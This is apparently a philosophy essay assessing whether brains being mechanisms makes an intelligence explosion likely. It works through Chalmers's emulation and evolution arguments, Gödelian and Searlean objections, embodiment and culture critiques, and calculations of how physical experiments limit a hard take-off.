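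Hans Bethe, who later led the bomb project's theoretical division, was in the group. He told Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, that he had calculated how likely two nitrogen nuclei were to react and found it "just incredibly unlikely". Emil Konopinski later did more thorough calculations at Los Alamos. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the result from a 1946 report by three of the project's scientists: "The energy losses to radiation always overcompensate the gains due to the reactions." Heated air loses energy faster than fusion can replace it, so the fire goes out.

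Teller and Bethe agreed that air consists of atoms, that nuclei obey laws and that a single pair of nitrogen nuclei could release energy. They could not tell from this whether the reaction would sustain itself, because that depended on how the energy gained compared with the energy lost. Similarly, two people can agree that minds are mechanisms and that one machine could improve another, and still not know whether the improvements would continue.

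Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the 1946 report assumed a rate that exaggerated the danger, and still found that energy losses would exceed energy gains. This was possible because physicists understood the process well enough to know what rate would be an exaggeration. Nobody has a comparable theory of how much a given gain in intelligence adds to the ability to design minds. We therefore can't rule out an intelligence explosion by calculating the worst case, or establish that one would happen by appealing to the laws of nature.

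### How far mechanism raises the odds

A defender might settle for the weaker claim that mechanism makes a hard take-off more likely without guaranteeing it. This is surely right, since mechanism removes one way for the explosion to fail. If human intelligence depended on something that engineers could never build or imitate, the argument would fail at its first step.

The other premises still have to hold. Suppose that someone is certain of mechanism and gives a probability of 0.8 to each of these five claims, in each case assuming that the ones before it are true:

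1. Engineers build a machine as intelligent as a human being.
2. Machines can go far above that level.
3. Gains in design ability keep pace with gains in intelligence.
4. Each round of improvement is short enough for the whole rise to take months.
5. The machines and their owners go ahead.

The probability that all five premises are true is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. This person believes every premise but should still put the odds at two to one against the conclusion. For even odds, each premise would need a probability of about 0.87. The figure of 0.8 is only an illustration, and the result is sensitive to it, rising to 0.77 at 0.95 each and falling to 0.03 at 0.5 each.

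Yudkowsky objects to this reasoning, which he calls the "multiple-stage fallacy". *Multiple stage fallacy*, a page on the Alignment Forum, gives his main example. In August 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump at best a 50 per cent chance at each, and so at most a 2 per cent chance overall. By late March Trump had passed four of them. On Silver's figures, Trump then had a 25 per cent chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put his chance of the nomination at 75 per cent.

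Yudkowsky calls the method "doomed" and identifies three faults. People forget to ask how likely each stage is given that the earlier ones succeeded, or they adjust their estimate too little. They leave out other routes to the same result. And they prefer middling probabilities, so a long enough list of stages will make almost anything look unlikely.

An example shows how large an error the first fault can cause. Suppose intelligence is equally likely to be easy or hard to improve, and that each of the five premises has a probability of 0.98 if it is easy and 0.62 if it is hard. Each premise then has an overall probability of 0.8. But each premise that holds is evidence that intelligence is easy to improve, so the probability of each premise given the earlier ones rises from 0.80 to 0.84, 0.88, 0.91 and 0.93. The product of these is about 0.50. Multiplying five figures of 0.8 instead gives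 about 0.33, which is about a third too low.

Premises about AI are probably correlated to some extent, because a discovery that makes human-level machines easy to build might also make them easy to improve. The correlation could also be negative. If engineers reached the human level only after decades of exhausting every promising idea, their success would be a reason to expect smaller gains afterwards.

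In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, jefftk (2016) defended the method after Yudkowsky criticized his estimate of the odds that doctors will one day revive people frozen after death. He agreed that the method can be misused and that it is hard to imagine a world where several surprising things have already happened. But he said that his own probabilities were conditional on the earlier steps, as they should be, and that he had looked for other routes and found none that mattered. He added that businesses use the same method to predict how many people will complete a series of steps, and that it works much better than guessing the total.

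jefftk is right that multiplying conditional probabilities is the correct way to find the probability that several things are all true, and Yudkowsky's complaint is about the numbers people put in. The comparison with business is less reassuring, since a company can count how many people completed each step last month, but there are no past intelligence explosions to count. Silver's case also doesn't prove much by itself, because unlikely things sometimes happen, and *Multiple stage fallacy* concedes that a low estimate may have been reasonable in 2015.

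The complaint about other routes is partly justified here, because the list above assumes that people first build a machine of human level. Chalmers notes that a less intelligent system might start the process if it were good enough at improving itself. If such a route had an independent 10 per cent chance of producing a hard take-off, the total would rise from 0.33 to 0.39. But adding routes can also make the total too high, which *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes as the same error in reverse. Ten independent routes with a 5 per cent chance each give a 40 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. If the true figure for each is 1 per cent, the total is under 10 per cent, and it is hard to tell 1 per cent from 5 per cent by intuition.

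None of these corrections increases the contribution of mechanism itself. The probability of a hard take-off is at least the probability of mechanism multiplied by the probability of a hard take-off given mechanism:

P(*H*) ≥ P(*M*) × P(*H* given *M*).

It follows that becoming certain of mechanism can multiply a person's estimate by at most 1/P(*M*). Someone who gives mechanism a probability of 0.5 can at most double their estimate. Some philosophers may be in roughly that position. Masley reports that 52 per cent of professional philosophers, and 60 per cent of philosophers of mind, accept or lean towards physicalism. Both figures are well short of the near-universal agreement that the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes. But mechanism is a weaker claim than physicalism, so its support is probably wider. For someone already 90 per cent sure of mechanism, certainty would raise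 the estimate by at most a ninth, for example from 0.30 to 0.33.

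## From a mechanistic brain to machines above human level

Mechanism bears most directly on the first two of the five claims in the calculation above: that engineers will build a machine as intelligent as a human being, and that machines can go far above that level. Chalmers defends the first with one argument from copying the brain and another from evolution. He defines human level as at least the intelligence of an average person, so even if both arguments succeed, a further argument is needed to show that machines can surpass the most intelligent people.

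### Copying the brain

The emulation argument has three premises:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. We will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If we emulate it, there will be AI.

There will therefore be AI before long, unless something such as a war or a ban prevents it. Emulating a brain here means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. An emulation of a chess player need not choose the same moves as the original, but it must play about as well.

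The first premise is mechanism. The third is true almost by definition, because an emulation behaves much as the original does and Chalmers judges intelligence by behaviour. The second is therefore the most open to doubt. Chalmers supports it by arguing that a machine consists of the smallest physical processes, which a simulation can follow as closely as anyone likes. This shows only that emulation is possible in principle. No foreseeable computer could follow every particle in a brain, so a practical emulation must leave out most of the detail and still preserve the behaviour.

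The computing power required depends on how much detail the simulation keeps. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) give the computing power needed to simulate one neuron at several levels of detail. Multiplying by the number of neurons in a human brain, somewhat fewer than 100 billion, gives the rough totals in the last column.

| Model of the neuron | Operations per second, one neuron | Operations per second, 100 billion neurons |
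|---|---|---|
| Extremely simple | 1,000 | 10¹⁴ |
| Electrically realistic | 1.2 million | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ |
| Realistic, with each neuron divided into compartments | 1.2 to 12 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ to 1.2 × 10²¹ |

Japan's K computer, the most powerful in the world when they wrote, managed about 10¹⁶ operations a second. That was more than enough for the simplest model, but about a twelfth of what the second needs and at most 1/12,000 of what the third needs. Nobody knows which level of detail is enough. An emulation also needs a map of the connections in an actual brain, which faster computers don't provide.

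In a commentary on the original article, Arkady Plotnitsky suggested that the brain may be too complex for anyone to emulate soon. Chalmers replied with a timetable that he admitted was not science. He expected good simulations of individual cells and their connections by the end of this century, and allowed a second century for any remaining structure that matters to intelligent behaviour and a third for the body and its surroundings. The argument is consistent with that timetable only because its "before long" means within centuries.

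Landgrebe and Smith go further in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, arguing that nobody can model a system as complex as the human brain well enough to emulate it. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that they show only a practical impossibility, given present mathematical techniques, and not a logical one. This is a good reply to the claim that emulation will never happen, but a weaker one to doubts that it will happen soon, because engineers can't emulate a brain until the practical obstacles are overcome.

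The AI researcher Igor Aleksander objected that people could not design a system more intelligent than themselves without complete self-knowledge and a complete theory of psychology. But people can copy things they don't understand. Chalmers argues that researchers could copy a brain by brute force first, then develop the theory by experimenting on the emulation.

### What evolution shows

The second argument is that since evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, people, who have foresight, should be able to produce intelligence too, and much faster.

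Someone could object that evolution had supernatural help. Chalmers isolates this objection by rewriting the premise to say that evolution produced intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously". A critic must then either deny this or give another reason why engineers could not do the same, such as that evolution needed a history too complicated to repeat or an enormous amount of luck.

The suggestion that evolution was lucky is more troubling, because we can infer little about it from our own existence. Shulman and Bostrom compare two possibilities. In the first, small improvements lead smoothly from the simplest nervous systems to brains like ours, and most planets with life end up with intelligent inhabitants. In the second, workable designs are so rare that only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life produces any. In both cases, everyone who asks how likely intelligence was to evolve lives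 on a planet where it did.

How much this weakens the argument depends on an unsettled question about probability. Under a rule called the self-indication assumption, a person's own existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. Suppose that intelligence evolves on one planet in ten if it is easy to evolve and on one in a thousand if it is hard, and that the two hypotheses are equally likely beforehand. There would be a hundred times as many civilisations if it is easy, so the rule raises the odds of that hypothesis to a hundred to one. Someone who rejects the rule, and thinks the universe is large enough to contain observers either way, stays at even odds. Chalmers is fairly sympathetic to the rule. Shulman and Bostrom warn that it supports easy evolution almost before anyone has looked at the evidence, which some people find objectionable.

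Other animals provide evidence that does not depend on the rule. Octopuses, crows and elephants are all fairly intelligent, and the last ancestor they all share with us resembled a flatworm. Our existence guarantees that our own ancestors became intelligent, but not that the octopus's did. Shulman draws three possible conclusions in a set of slides. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve. The last step, from the level of a chimpanzee or a crow to ours, may be the hard one. Or the flatworm's brain may have been an unlikely development that later evolution could easily extend. These animals are evidence against many, but not all, accounts in which intelligence is extremely hard to evolve.

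Even if evolution needed no special luck, engineers could not simply rerun it. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that the animals alive at any one time have about 10²⁵ neurons between them, about a tenth of them in insects. To simulate a billion years of their activity in a single year, with the simplest model of a neuron in the table, would take

10²⁵ × 10³ × 10⁹ = 10³⁷ operations per second.

Their own range runs from 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴, depending on the level of detail. At the rate of progress they assumed, a century of improvement would multiply the K computer's power by about 10¹⁵, which would still fall short of the lowest figure.

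Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste. They would not have to reinvent the chemistry of the cell, evolve immune systems against parasites, or keep producing mutations that have always been lethal. They could also select for intelligence directly, whereas natural selection favored it only where its benefits exceeded drawbacks such as slower growth. But Shulman and Bostrom can't say whether the efficiency gain would be five orders of magnitude or twenty-five. The argument from evolution therefore depends on how clever engineers are, which is roughly what it was meant to establish. Chalmers now gives it a secondary role and relies mainly on emulation.

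### Gödel's theorem

The best-known mathematical objection comes from the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas, and Good replied to it in the 1960s. It starts from a theorem about formal systems that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them, and a computer can print the theorems one after another. A system is consistent if it never proves a contradiction. For any consistent system that includes ordinary arithmetic, Gödel showed how to write a sentence, G, which means in effect "the system cannot prove G". If the system could prove G, it could also prove the opposite, so it would be inconsistent. The system therefore cannot prove G, and since that is what G means, G is true.

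In *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, Lucas (1961) argued that every machine is a formal system in physical form. If so, any consistent machine that can do arithmetic is unable to prove some sentence that a person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see is true. He concluded that no machine is an adequate model of the mind.

Good first replied in *New Scientist* in 1965, the year of his paper on the ultraintelligent machine, but that reply contained a mistake. His second reply, *Human and Machine Logic* (1967, reprinted as Good 2003), points out that Gödel's method for writing G is itself mechanical. A person can defeat the first computer by writing down its G, but a second computer that runs Gödel's method can do the same, and so "put the human operator out of a job", as Lucas quotes him.

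If an engineer adds G to the first system as an axiom, the new system has its own Gödel sentence, and so does the next. A single program can print the theorems of every system in this infinite series, but that program has a Gödel sentence too, so the same step can be repeated after the whole series. Mathematicians label these further stages with transfinite ordinals, which continue counting past the whole numbers. Good pictured them as a series of gods called Zeus, with one more Zeus who made the whole series, another who made him, and so on.

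Good said that anyone still defending the mind's special powers would have to argue from this kind of counting, not from Gödel's theorem. He believed that a well-written program could take the counting as far as any person could. He answered the objection that people can always improve a given program by saying that engineers could presumably program the improvement process too. This resembles the step from one machine to a better one in his 1965 paper, although here he was interested in what programs can do, not how quickly.

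He had earlier assumed that a computer's finite internal memory would keep it from reaching some of these ordinals. Alan Tritter pointed out the error. A computer with an unlimited tape to write on needs only one bit of internal memory, though it would be intolerably slow.

Good's second computer did not satisfy Lucas. In a rejoinder reprinted alongside Good's article in *Human and Machine Logic*, Lucas (2003) said that he had proposed a matching game, not a contest of one-upmanship. In that game, the mechanist must name one machine as the equal of one person. If the person can see the truth of a sentence that this machine can't prove, the two are not equal, and bringing in another machine doesn't help.

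Lucas is right about that, but the person in his argument needs to know that the machine is consistent. Giolito (2003), in *Introduction to Lucas's argument against Mechanism by means of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem*, explains why this is difficult. Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. If the person can't establish it either, they know only that G is true *if* the system is consistent, and the machine can prove that too. Lucas replies that people can sometimes prove consistency from outside the system, as Gerhard Gentzen did for arithmetic. Doing this for a program as complicated as a mathematician's brain would be much harder, and the mathematician may not be consistent.

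According to Kossak, logicians have analysed and rejected both Lucas's argument and that of Penrose, who revived the idea. Gödel himself concluded more cautiously from his work that either no algorithm captures the human mathematical mind or some mathematical problems are absolutely undecidable. He believed both were true but could not see how to prove either.

The dispute matters less for an intelligence explosion than it seems to. Lucas says he is asking whether minds and machines are the same, not which is superior. A machine that can't prove one peculiar sentence about itself might still design better machines than any person can. Lucas also argues against the claim that minds are Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Chalmers replies that an AI need not be a computer in this sense. If Penrose is right that the brain uses quantum processes that no algorithm can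 reproduce, engineers could try to build devices that use them too.

### Rules, understanding and classes of computer

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus objected that the brain does not work by applying explicit rules to symbols. People recognise a friend's face, for example, without following a list of instructions. According to Chalmers, Dreyfus still allows that the brain may be another kind of mechanical system, such as a network of simple connected units. An artificial neural network stores what it has learned in the strengths of its connections, and no single connection need correspond to a rule about faces. Good's 1965 design was a network of this kind, and so are today's leading AI systems. Dreyfus's objection therefore counts against rule-based AI, which engineers have largely moved away from.

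John Searle's objection applies even to a machine that behaves perfectly. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a book of rules for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions, and he passes back answers that look like a fluent speaker's. Searle says the man understands none of the Chinese, and that a computer running a program is in the same position. Ned Block raised a related doubt about systems that behave intelligently.

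In the 2020 PhilPapers survey (PhilPeople, *Survey Results*), 67 per cent of those who answered the question accepted or leaned towards Searle's view that the room does not understand Chinese, and 18 per cent took the opposite view. But the room's answers are just as good either way. A machine that designed better chips this way would have the same effect on the next generation of machines whether or not it understood the designs. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield also emphasises understanding. Chalmers replies that the argument works equally well if intelligence is understanding, because the case for copying a brain then becomes a case for machines that understand.

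The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord argues from the theory of computation, sorting systems into classes by what they can compute. Ordinary computers are in the class of Turing machines, and above it is a class of hypothetical systems that can solve problems no Turing machine can. He mainly argues that a system in the lower class can never create one in the higher class, so AI can never lead to anything far beyond human intelligence. He adds that people belong to the higher class and AI is confined to the lower, so AI can't reach even the human level.

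Chalmers has two replies to the main argument. First, a single class can contain a great range of intelligence. If people are in the lower class, so are mice, apes and Einstein, and Bringsjord gives no reason to think Einstein is near the top. Second, the theory limits only what a computer can create from its own resources and its digital inputs and outputs. If nature contains processes more powerful than Turing machines, a computer might direct the assembly of a device that uses them, just as a person can use an ordinary drill to build a more powerful one.

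The additional argument is no stronger. Bringsjord needs Gödel's theorem, or something like it, to place people in the higher class. And if natural processes put us in that class, engineers might use the same processes in a machine.

### Dualism and physicalism

The remaining objection is that mechanism is false. René Descartes held that the mind is a non-physical thing that acts on the body. If non-physical processes guide behaviour, a perfect copy of the brain might behave quite differently from a person, or do nothing intelligent.

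This objection succeeds only if the non-physical processes affect intelligent behaviour and engineers can neither create them nor find a substitute. If consciousness is non-physical but has no effect on what people do, the copy still behaves as they do. If it has effects that follow regular patterns, a machine may be able to imitate them. Chalmers thinks there is little evidence for dualism strong enough to meet both conditions, although he does not regard the matter as settled while we know so little about the brain.

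A physicalist could make a similar objection. Suppose intelligence depends on a physical process that occurs only in living tissue and that nobody can reproduce or imitate by other means. The brain would be a mechanism, but engineers could never build its equal. This would block the step for the same reason Descartes's soul would, because engineers would lack something that intelligent behaviour depends on. The objections of Dreyfus and Searle do not go that far, and neither does Penrose's unless engineers can never reproduce or imitate his quantum processes.

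The step to human-level machines thus does not require physicalism, and Chalmers accepts the step despite his sympathy with dualism. In the latest PhilPapers survey, from 2020, 32.1 per cent of the 1,733 philosophers who answered accepted or leaned towards non-physicalism about the mind, according to PhilPeople, compared with the 52 per cent already mentioned for physicalism. Another 16.6 per cent gave some other answer. On a question specifically about consciousness, 22 per cent favoured dualism. The survey had no question on whether anything non-physical moves the body in ways that a machine could never match. The number of philosophers who would reject the step for that reason is therefore unknown, but it is probably much lower than 32 per cent.

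### Past the human level

Chalmers's next premise, the extension premise, is that if engineers build a machine as intelligent as an average person, a machine more intelligent than any human will follow within decades. He bases this on how technology usually develops. New computer products soon become obsolete because their makers improve them. The same should happen to AI if people create it by what he calls an extendible method, one that they can easily improve.

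Not every method is extendible. The usual way of creating human intelligence is to have children, and Chalmers observes that better sex does not produce cleverer babies. Emulation has a similar defect, because a more accurate copy of an average brain would still have only average intelligence. Copying a genius would only reach the top of the human range. Faster hardware would make the emulated genius think faster, but Chalmers does not count that as an increase in intelligence.

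This creates some tension between his first two premises. Emulation is his main reason for expecting human-level AI, yet it is the method least likely to lead beyond human level by itself. He answers that emulations would help people find another method. Researchers could run large groups of them at high speed to work on AI, and could alter them to learn how brains produce intelligence. This is plausible, but finding the other method is a second engineering problem, and it might take much longer to solve than emulation.

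Other methods look easier to extend. Programmers can usually improve a program, and researchers who train a system by machine learning can improve the learning algorithm or continue the training. A system that only imitates human work might level off near the best work it was trained on, though, while one that learns by trial and error can keep improving as long as the results show which answers are better. Chalmers doubted that direct programming would be the successful route but left the others open.

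Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, objected that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers replies that a small extension is enough at this stage, because the machine only has to surpass the most intelligent human. This has some support, since average people and geniuses have brains built to nearly the same plan, so the difference between them probably does not require a wholly new design. A later premise covers the much larger step from there to a machine as far above us in intelligence as we are above mice.

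In 2010 Chalmers wrote that no one had come close to finding the right algorithms for human-level AI. He would have been surprised to see it within three decades, but put the chance of it arriving before 2100 at somewhat over one-half. As of October 2026, AI systems outperform human experts at some intellectual tasks and fall short of them at others, and people disagree about whether any existing system deserves to be called human-level. Shulman and Bostrom had expected this unevenness, noting in 2012 that software was already superhuman in many fields and that a machine exactly as good as a person at everything was unlikely, except perhaps through close emulation of a brain. A machine that matched us at the tasks we do best would probably be far better than us at the rest, so it might cross the human range in some abilities long before it did in others.

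### Whether people are near a limit

Progress might stop at about the human level for three reasons. People might be as intelligent as anything can be. They might be at a local maximum, where any small change would make them less intelligent even though much greater intelligence is possible. Or intelligence might go much higher, but our ability to create it might run out at the human level. Chalmers considers all three and finds none of them very plausible.

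The history of the brain makes it unlikely that human intelligence is already at a ceiling. Shulman and Bostrom point out that greater intelligence often requires more energy and delays maturity, and that it has less time to benefit an animal whose life is short. Our brains are therefore a compromise between intelligence and survival. A machine on mains power doesn't face the same compromise. IQ scores have also risen by about three points per decade, a trend Chalmers discusses in reply to the economist Robin Hanson. This is only weak evidence against a ceiling, because people may simply have become better at the tests.

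A local maximum is harder to dismiss. It would seriously hinder anyone trying to improve a copied brain through small changes, since each change might make it worse. Evolution has to move in small steps, and every ancestor has to survive. Engineers can start from a different design and tolerate years of bad prototypes, so they have a better chance of reaching higher intelligence. As for the third possibility, nothing obvious connects a species' own level of intelligence with the highest level it can build.

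An intelligence explosion might also start from biological brains. Drugs, genetic changes, surgery or implants could make people more intelligent, and those people could find further improvements. Chalmers suspects that this would be at best the first stage of an explosion, because the biological part would still limit the speed of thought and perhaps its quality.

### The physical room above us

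Physics allows machines to be much faster than brains. A neuron rarely fires more than a few hundred times a second, while the transistors in an ordinary processor can switch several billion times a second, roughly ten million times as often. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres per second, while light in an optical fibre travels at about 200 million metres per second. A nerve signal takes about a millisecond to cross ten centimetres of brain, and light in a fibre covers about 200 kilometres in the same time. A machine could therefore be vastly larger than a head and its parts could still communicate as quickly as the parts of a brain.

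Energy sets a limit too, but a distant one. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, derived the least heat that a computer must give off when it erases one bit of information:

*E* = *kT* ln 2,

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At body temperature this comes to about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A human brain uses around 20 watts and has something like 100 trillion synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to another. If each synapse passes one signal a second, a signal costs about 2 × 10⁻¹³ joules, or nearly 70 million times Landauer's minimum for a bit. The comparison is rough, because a signal at a synapse does more than erase one bit. Landauer's limit also applies only to steps that destroy information, and a computer can in principle avoid many of these.

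These limits apply to computation, but the intelligence a given amount of computation produces also depends on the method. A person looking for a name in an alphabetical directory of a million entries will check about half a million on average if they read from the beginning. If they open it in the middle, discard the half that can't contain the name, and repeat, they need only about twenty checks. A machine could likewise become more capable through better methods, without faster hardware.

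Conversely, a huge increase in computing power can achieve very little. Suppose a computer finds the shortest route through 20 cities by trying every possible order. The number of orders grows so steeply that a computer a million times faster could manage only 24 cities in the same time. If designing a better mind resembles the directory example, with good methods still to be found, machines might become far more intelligent than us on hardware like today's. If it resembles the route example, they could use all the speed that physics allows and end up only a little more intelligent than we are.

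## Bodies, surroundings and culture

The estimates above compare computers with brains. A mechanist might object that the brain is only part of what produces human intelligence. An engineer who designs a bridge uses eyes and hands, a computer, steel strength tables, lessons from teachers, and colleagues who check the sums. All of these are as physical as neurons, and a mechanistic view gives no reason to count only the brain. A machine that matched the engineer's brain would then match only part of the system that designs bridges.

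Two ideas from philosophy and cognitive science develop this objection. Embodied cognition is the view that an organism's body, including its senses and movements, shapes how it thinks. Extended cognition, which Chalmers and the philosopher Andy Clark proposed in 1998, counts some objects outside the body as parts of the mind. For example, someone who multiplies 347 by 86 on paper keeps the intermediate results on the page instead of in memory, so the page is part of how they find the answer. A mechanist who accepts either view can doubt that a clever machine would improve itself quickly, because much of the work might have to happen outside the machine.

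### Greenfield and Heylighen

Susan Greenfield and Francis Heylighen, who works in cybernetics, criticised the emulation argument in a 2012 symposium on Chalmers's article. Awret (2012), the guest editor, summarises their objections in *Introduction*. Greenfield holds that the brain does not work by computation. Philosophers often imagine replacing a person's neurons one at a time with artificial parts. Greenfield accepts that this thought experiment is logically coherent but considers it meaningless in practice. She also thinks that values, understanding and wisdom require consciousness.

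Her doubt about replacing neurons is reasonable when applied to copying brains, but engineers may have other ways to build an intelligent machine. Her point about consciousness would weaken the case for an explosion if unconscious machines were worse designers, perhaps because they chose the wrong problems to work on. Engineers could test this by comparing the machines' designs with people's.

In *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), Heylighen argues that intelligence depends on a rich, continuous exchange between an organism's senses, its movements and the world, and so could not arise in a closed system. According to Awret, he also thinks that nobody can simulate senses that evolution has refined over hundreds of millions of years, and that an AI confined to a virtual world would be much less capable.

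Heylighen expects superhuman intelligence to emerge from a network of people, computers and other technologies, which he calls the "Global Brain". How fast such a network changes would presumably depend partly on how fast people learn and agree, so his view fits a soft take-off better than a hard one.

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of the magazine *WIRED*, also thinks the body matters. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kelly (2017) says that the gut's nervous system affects our decisions, and predicts that a mind in "dry silicon" would think differently from one in wet tissue. But he regards this difference as an AI's main advantage, since an AI might solve problems that we can't. If he is right, engineers may never build a humanlike mind from silicon, but they could still build a machine that designs machines better than we do.

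### What civilisation contributes

The AI researcher François Chollet put more weight on culture in a 2017 essay against the intelligence explosion. He argued that intelligence is always fitted to a particular situation, and that most human intelligence is stored outside individual brains, in civilisation. In a later interview, AI Podcast's *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, he said that the idea of an explosion relies on an implicit definition of intelligence. If the definition covers only what happens inside one brain or program, improving that program might add little to what it can achieve.

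Cegłowski illustrates the same point with the television comedy *Gilligan's Island*, in which the castaways can't build a boat even though one of them is a brilliant professor. He adds that Intel's best chip designers, alone on a desert island, would need centuries before they could start making microchips again. They would know how a chip works but would have no purified silicon, no machine tools and nobody to make either.

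*The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) reserves "intelligence" for an individual's cognitive capacity and uses "techne" for a more general ability to solve problems, for example with tools. In these terms, the designers on the island keep their intelligence but lose most of their techne.

In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky responded to Chollet's complaint that believers in the explosion treat intelligence as a superpower that lets its owner reshape the world. He replied that this is a good description of how a human being would look to a chimpanzee, and that the civilisation of 2017 could be said to have "magic" from the standpoint of 1517.

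The second example actually supports Chollet. People in 1517 had much the same brains as people in 2017, so the "magic" came from five centuries of accumulated tools and knowledge. The chimpanzee is a better example for Yudkowsky. Several families have raised chimpanzees in their homes, with access to human language and tools, and none of the animals learned to hold a conversation. How much civilisation adds to a brain depends on how well that brain can use it. A machine somewhat better than us at using it might therefore gain a lot from the same libraries and laboratories.

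The machine's makers would presumably give it access to much of what people have written, and it could order parts from existing factories. The examples show that an intelligent machine would depend on civilisation, which is a serious objection to the idea that a program could improve itself without outside help. They do not show that the machine would lack that help, but they do suggest that its progress might depend on how fast suppliers, factories and laboratories respond.

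### Does every machine need a childhood?

Cegłowski also argues that intelligent creatures need a long time to grow up. Even the cleverest person begins as a helpless baby and spends years interacting with the world and other people. The first AI would have only humans to interact with, so he expects it to develop on human timescales. He says that more intelligent animals take longer to develop, and if AI followed that pattern, people might have to look after it for decades before it became dangerous.

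This might be true of the first machine but not of the second. Every human child has to learn to speak from the beginning, but engineers can copy a trained program as quickly as any other file, so a million copies would need only one period of learning. If a new design can't use what the old one learned, however, each generation would have to learn from the beginning.

Recorded experience can also shorten the first childhood. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would get through about 44 million words a year. A recent language model might train on ten trillion words, which would take that person roughly 230,000 years to read, but developers train such models in months. Text contains only what people have observed and written down, though, so a system that has read everything about cancer still has to wait for the results of the next trial.

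### Giving the machine a body

Replying to Greenfield, Heylighen and the psychiatrist Chris Nunn, who emphasised culture, Chalmers says that his argument does not equate intelligence with processing information. If bodies and culture are essential, he says, engineers can give the AI a robotic body and surround it with other intelligent systems. Or, extending the emulation argument, they can simulate a brain together with its physical and cultural environment. He accepts that this may take more resources than simulating a brain alone, and his timetable of centuries allows for it.

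He answers another of Heylighen's objections in the same way. Heylighen suggested that an AI without values would lack a resource it needs, and that this would slow an explosion until it levelled off. But his only reason for thinking an AI would lack values was that values require a rich environment, so the objection does not apply to an AI that has one.

This reply rebuts the claim that such machines are impossible. Unless the body or its surroundings do something that engineers can never reproduce, the argument for human-level AI still holds, though building it would take more work. The reply gives much less support to a hard take-off, because a robot that learns by handling objects has to wait for them to fall, cool or break. A simulated environment could run faster, but somebody would first have to find out how the real one behaves.

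Robin Hanson, in the same symposium, thought forecasters should track what groups achieve instead of the abilities of individual systems. Chalmers replied that economic and cultural development was unlikely, within centuries, to raise a community's intelligence by as much as the difference between a mouse and a human. Hanson himself had noted an increase of that size over the last 100,000 years. But a large population of machines might develop its own culture much faster than people do, at least in subjects where the machines could check ideas without waiting for results from the outside world.

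Good anticipated part of this discussion in 1965. He wanted the artificial neural network to be well integrated with its "sensorium and motorium", meaning its inputs and outputs, so that it could learn from experience. He also expected the machine to be easier to educate if it was "somewhat of a robot", because what a robot does is concrete. He estimated that simulating the neurons of a brain "and of a whole man" would cost a hundred billion dollars, which did not include limbs, a home or a school. At ten dollars each, the money would pay for ten billion neurons, about twice as many as he thought the cerebral cortex contained.

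Good also came close to the idea of extended cognition. He recalled that M. H. A. Newman had suggested to him in 1946 that a mathematician might use an electronic computer as "rough paper". He predicted that until somebody built an ultraintelligent machine, people and machines working very closely together might achieve the best intellectual results. He thought that choosing the network's settings, and even the approach to its design, would depend on "speculation, theory, and experiment". But he does not mention the experiments in his paragraph on the intelligence explosion.

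### Waiting for experiments

Kelly calls this omission "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. Kelly argues that nobody could discover how cells age by reading the existing literature and thinking about it, because the literature does not contain enough data. Someone has to do the experiments, which can go no faster than the cells' metabolism. Physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would still need a collider to learn anything new about subatomic particles.

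Simulation can replace some of these experiments. Kelly objects that a simulation can run faster than the real thing only by leaving something out, and that researchers still have to test it against reality. That is true, but the missing details are often unimportant. A weather simulation leaves out nearly every movement of the air, yet it can forecast next week's weather in hours and often get it roughly right. Kelly accepts that simulations can help researchers choose the most promising experiments, and he expects AI to speed up discovery significantly, but he rejects the idea of instant progress.

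A simple calculation shows how much difference the waiting can make. Suppose that a designer of computer chips thinks for 90 days and then waits 90 days for a factory to make the chip and for engineers to test it. Each cycle takes 180 days. A machine that thinks a million times faster finishes its part in about eight seconds, but the factory and the tests still take 90 days. The overall speed-up is

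180 days ÷ (90 days + 8 seconds) ≈ 1.999998,

or just under two. The same figures would apply to a drug that took 90 days to test, though clinical trials usually take much longer. Making the machine's thought faster still would gain almost nothing. For faster thought to make the cycle a hundred times shorter, the physical work would have to take less than two of the original 180 days.

The limit of two applies to the number of cycles, and a better designer might achieve more in each one. It could also test many designs at once. Suppose each new design has an independent chance of one in a thousand of working. Testing them one after another, at 90 days each, would take about 250 years on average to find one that works. Testing a thousand together gives a 63 per cent chance that at least one works within the first 90 days. But this takes a thousand times the factory capacity, and it doesn't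 help when each design depends on the results of the last.

A fixed delay also changes the speed explosion that Chalmers credits to Solomonoff. In that example, the designers' thinking never adds up to more than four years, however many times the speed doubles. If each new chip also takes a quarter of a year to make, the total after *n* doublings is nearly

4 + *n*/4 years

once *n* is large. Ten doublings take about six and a half years and twenty take about nine. Speed no longer becomes infinite, but it eventually doubles about every three months, which is still extremely fast by the standards of any existing industry. Physical delay can therefore turn a hard take-off into one that lasts several years without stopping it.

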